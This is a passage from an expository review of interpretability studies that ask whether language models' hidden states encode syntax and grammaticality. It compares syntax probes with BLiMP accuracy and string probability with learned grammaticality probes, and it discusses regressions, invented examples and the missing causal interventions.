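Measuring behaviour and probe accuracy on the same models avoids both problems. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) does this for 32 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and RoBERTa. It tests whether the models whose hidden states yield better syntax trees also do better on BLiMP.

They trained three syntax probes on newspaper text. One was the structural probe, which reads the distances between words in a dependency tree. Another was a variant of it that rotates the hidden state and rescales each dimension. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so its links have a direction. Agarwal and colleagues applied each probe to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and calculated the share of links it got right. They then fitted a straight line to the results, with one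 point per model:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

Here $y$ is a model's accuracy on BLiMP and $x$ is the share of correct links that its probe finds. If the slope $\beta_1$ were 0.5, we would expect a model whose probe found 10 percentage points more of the links to score 5 points higher on BLiMP.

| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
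| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control without syntax | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in accuracy the line explains, with a correction for chance that can make it negative. For the structural probe, the line explains about 5 per cent.

A model with better hidden states in general might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, even if the two had nothing else in common. Graichen and colleagues found that models that do well on one BLiMP category tend to do well on the others, which makes this plausible. To test for this confound, the control probe takes pairs of words with the same part of speech and predicts their distance in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. Its slope was almost the same as the structural probe's, although its score measures something different, so even the weak trend may have nothing to do with syntax.

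But 32 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's slope. The correlation is about 0.28, and with 32 models it would have to reach 0.35 to be significant. Many of the models are also closely related, such as the four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases.

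Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for 13 categories of BLiMP. The structural probe predicted accuracy in only one, anaphor agreement, which requires *themselves* rather than *herself* after "Many girls insulted". The slope was 0.165 (p = 0.019, corrected for multiple tests), with an adjusted R² of 0.268. The rotating variant gave a similar result, but the head-word probe did not.

They distrust this result because the control probe also predicted one category, irregular forms such as *broke* and *broken*, about equally well (p = 0.009, adjusted R² = 0.299). If a probe without syntax can do this, a single correlation for a syntax probe is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

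This comparison weakens the evidence less than it seems to. The control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168 (p = 0.040). Irregular forms depend on knowledge of individual words, which may be why a probe for word information predicts them. Subject-verb agreement is a better reason for doubt. It should depend on the tree at least as much as anaphor agreement does, but its slope was −0.108.

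### The link that decides the answer

A score for the whole tree may be the wrong measure. "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" has six links between its words, and only the one between *prints* and *aggravate* shows which noun the verb agrees with. A probe that misses only this link scores 83 per cent, while one that finds only this link scores 17 per cent. Even the complete tree does not mark *prints* as plural, which the model also needs to represent to get the agreement right.

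Agarwal and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking the deciding link in four of the hardest BLiMP groups, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies. For agreement, this link joins the subject and the verb; for filler-gap dependencies, it joins a word such as *what* to the verb whose object it is. They had to leave out sentences in which the parser links the subject to a main verb instead of the auxiliary that agrees with it, which left only 236 of the 1,000 pairs in one agreement group and 345 of the 1,000 in the other.

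They then counted how often the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on the same item. In three of the four groups, this match rate was between 40 and 60 per cent for most models, around the 50 per cent expected from two fair coin flips.

The match rate also depends on how often the probe and the model succeed, whether or not their successes are related. Here is an invented set of 100 sentences:

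| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the link | 50 | 0 |
| Probe misses the link | 40 | 10 |

All ten of the model's errors are on sentences where the probe missed the link, so the probe's results and the model's are as closely related as these totals allow, yet they match on only 60 per cent of sentences. Comparing the model's accuracy when the probe finds the link (100 per cent) and when it does not (80 per cent) would be more informative.

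Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only with whole-tree scores. In just 8 of the 67 BLiMP groups, at least five models had significantly better trees for the items they got right. This is good evidence that the overall quality of the decoded tree is a poor predictor of whether a model will choose the right sentence, but it doesn't show whether accuracy on the specific link that determines the right sentence is a better one.

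### Are behavioural tests the gold standard?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not reliably reveal a model's syntactic knowledge, and that external tests remain the gold standard. This is sound advice for anyone choosing a model that has to follow English grammar, because BLiMP measures that ability directly and none of the syntax probes predicted it well.

The models may still use the information the probes find, because differences between models do not show how any one model works. For example, suppose a family of invented networks chooses a verb with the rule $m = 2h_2 + ka$. As before, $h_2$ is the subject's number, $a$ is the nearest noun's number, and a positive $m$ favours *are*. The networks differ only in $k$, the influence of the nearest noun. The table gives results for a plural subject followed by a singular attractor.

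| $k$ | $m$ | Verb choice | Probe accuracy for subject number | Change in $m$ when $h_2$ is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Right | 100% | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | Right | 100% | −4 |
| 3 | −1 | Wrong | 100% | −4 |

Every network uses the subject's number to the same extent, but probe accuracy still cannot predict which of them will choose the right verb, because that depends on $k$. The correlation between probe accuracy and verb accuracy across models therefore cannot prove whether they use the subject's number. Even a strong correlation could arise because larger models are better at choosing verbs and also store a clearer copy of the subject's number that they never use.

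Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did no interventions, and add that without a correlation there was no relationship to test for causality. The invented networks show why this reasoning fails, and there is also evidence against it from real models. Arora and colleagues changed the predictions of two of the same 32 models, the Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion weights, by editing along probe directions. They trained each probe to detect one grammatical contrast, so their results do not show that the models use a whole syntax tree.

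### What string probability can reveal

Behavioural tests have also drawn criticism. BLiMP treats a higher probability for the grammatical sentence as a sign of grammatical knowledge, but a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) discusses two objections.

The linguist Roni Katzir argues that the distinction between likely and grammatical sentences is "entirely foreign" to language models. Li and Kim (2026) report in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* that he supports this with cases where a model prefers a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

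Evelina Leivada and colleagues point out that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that can recognise an ungrammatical sentence only by comparing it with a matched grammatical one differs from people in an important way. They argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues reply with a simple account of how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ and usually expresses it grammatically ($g = 1$), but sometimes makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a sentence $s$ is then

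$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

If errors are rare and each message has one grammatical form, this simplifies for a minimal pair to roughly

$$P(s^{+}) \approx P(m), \qquad P(s^{-}) \approx e\,P(m)$$

where $e$ is a small number that reflects how likely the error is. The message affects both sentences equally, so comparing them isolates the effect of grammar. Here are some invented probabilities with $e$ = 1/1,000:

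| | Grammatical | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Rare message | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Within each pair, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the ungrammatical one. But the common message with an error is ten times as likely as the rare message without one, so no probability threshold can separate the two columns. Similarly, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon.

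Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of pairs. To test whether a probability threshold could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, they pooled the sentences and calculated the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, even when they adjusted the probabilities for length or word frequency.

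The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair also rose and fell together, and larger differences in probability went with larger differences in human ratings. In English, this agreement with human ratings weakened when the two sentences differed more in meaning, as the account predicts, but the Chinese results did not clearly show this.

This answers the demand for a threshold well, because even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would fail that test if its probabilities also reflected the message. It doesn't answer Katzir, because the formula describes how people produce text, and any model that estimated the resulting probabilities well would produce these results, whether or not it represented grammaticality separately from meaning. Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can judge single sentences. Evidence on both points has to come from inside the model.

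### A probe for grammaticality

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for such evidence in six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a corrupted copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion, for instance, turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?". They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies using the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

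The probe never saw a linguist's example in training, so BLiMP is a demanding test of whether it learned anything general. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B in seven of the BLiMP categories:

| | Pairs (%): probability | Pairs (%): probe | Single sentences (AUC): probability | Single sentences (AUC): probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 83 | 95 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 93 | 99 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
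| Negative polarity items | 71 | 91 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 67 | 83 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Island effects | 65 | 78 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Anaphor agreement | 99 | 98 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Ellipsis | 82 | 74 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

For anaphor agreement and ellipsis, string probability was better than the probe on pairs in all six models. Over all of BLiMP, the probe's advantage on pairs ranged from about 13 points in Gemma-2-9B to about 1 point in OLMo-3-7B.

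The results on pairs are less impressive than they seem because the string-probability baseline is low. These models scored only 75 to 80 per cent by that measure, while the much smaller GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent in the original BLiMP study. Wang and colleagues averaged the log probability over the tokens of each sentence instead of summing it. They chose averaging because it worked better, but it may have lowered accuracy on pairs.

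The results on single sentences are stronger and bear directly on the objection from Leivada and colleagues. On CoLA, a collection of separately labelled sentences, the probe had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for string probability. A single hidden state therefore contains information about a sentence's grammaticality that is not clear from the sentence's probability.

The probe was worse than string probability at judging plausibility in pairs of grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and the less plausible "The actor won the battle". If the probe were simply a better measure of how likely a sentence is, it should have done well on these pairs too. Its scores also correlated only weakly with string probability on BLiMP (rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31).

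The same English probe worked to some extent in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, it reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for string probability. But on Dutch minimal pairs, string probability did better in all four models tested.

### Separating grammaticality from probability

Li and Kim tested 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion weights, with an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction:

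$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{grammatical}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

The probe classifies a sentence with state $\mathbf{x}$ as grammatical if $\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{x} > 0$. To stop it from relying on particular words, Li and Kim first subtracted from each state the average state for the word or punctuation mark at that position.

The probe was trained on examples from linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested on the 67 groups in BLiMP. It counted as successful on a group if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points and the difference was significant. Its success rate ranged from 13 per cent of groups in the smallest Pythia to 94 per cent in the largest Qwen3. On minimal pairs, its results ranged from 13.4 points below string probability to 6.9 points above it, and were generally better in larger models.

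The signal also generalised across rules. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on one BLiMP group succeeded in 94 per cent of tests across 40 groups, and most of these tests used a different group from the one in training. In the smallest Pythia model, probes succeeded in only 8 per cent of tests.

To check that the probe was not just measuring probability, Li and Kim trained it on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to label improbable sentences grammatical and would have failed on new sentences. The probe's accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points.

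This rules out the probability of the whole sentence as an explanation, but the probe may still be detecting a single unexpected word. In "These dogs likes to jump", *likes* is less expected than *like* would be, however common or rare the rest of the sentence is.

Li and Kim found some evidence against this in a further experiment, using sentences in which every verb has an unsuitable subject or object, so even the grammatical ones contain something unexpected. Probes trained on plausible sentences were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on these than on plausible ones. The probes can therefore distinguish a grammatical error from at least this kind of oddity.

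They also removed from the probe any direction it shared with plausibility, truth and other properties unrelated to grammar. They used the projection that Ravfogel and colleagues had used to erase properties from hidden states, but applied it to the probe and left the model unchanged. The probe then worked almost as well as before. When they instead removed a direction taken from probes for other grammatical rules, the probe could no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

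### Does the model use the signal?

Neither study of grammaticality includes an intervention on a model. Wang and colleagues found that a probe could work with only about ten values from the hidden states, but they did not switch those values off. Li and Kim leave causal questions to future work. Neither paper therefore tests whether the models use this information, which could be a copy that has no effect on their output.

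The probed signal also comes too late to influence the model's choice between *like* and *likes*. A left-to-right model assigns probabilities to both verbs using the state at *dogs*, before it reads either one. Wang and colleagues probed the state at the end of the sentence, and Li and Kim probed the same position or the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical. The same problem applies to the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected at the last word of each sentence.

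The choice of layer matters too. Li and Kim probed the final layer, where a state affects only the prediction of the next word. At the full stop, that is the first word after the sentence. Wang and colleagues mostly used middle layers, whose states can also affect how the model processes later words, so the signal they found could have a wider influence.

A model might use the grammaticality signal to predict further errors, since a text with one mistake is likely to contain more. To test this, a researcher could move a middle-layer state at the end of a grammatical sentence towards "ungrammatical" and measure whether the model then gives more probability to errors in the next sentence. Edits along a plausibility direction and along random directions would serve as controls. To change the choice between *like* and *likes*, the edit would have to come earlier, at *dogs*, before any error has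 occurred. Li and Kim found no grammaticality signal just before the word that breaks the rule, and the choice of verb form at that point depends on the subject's number.
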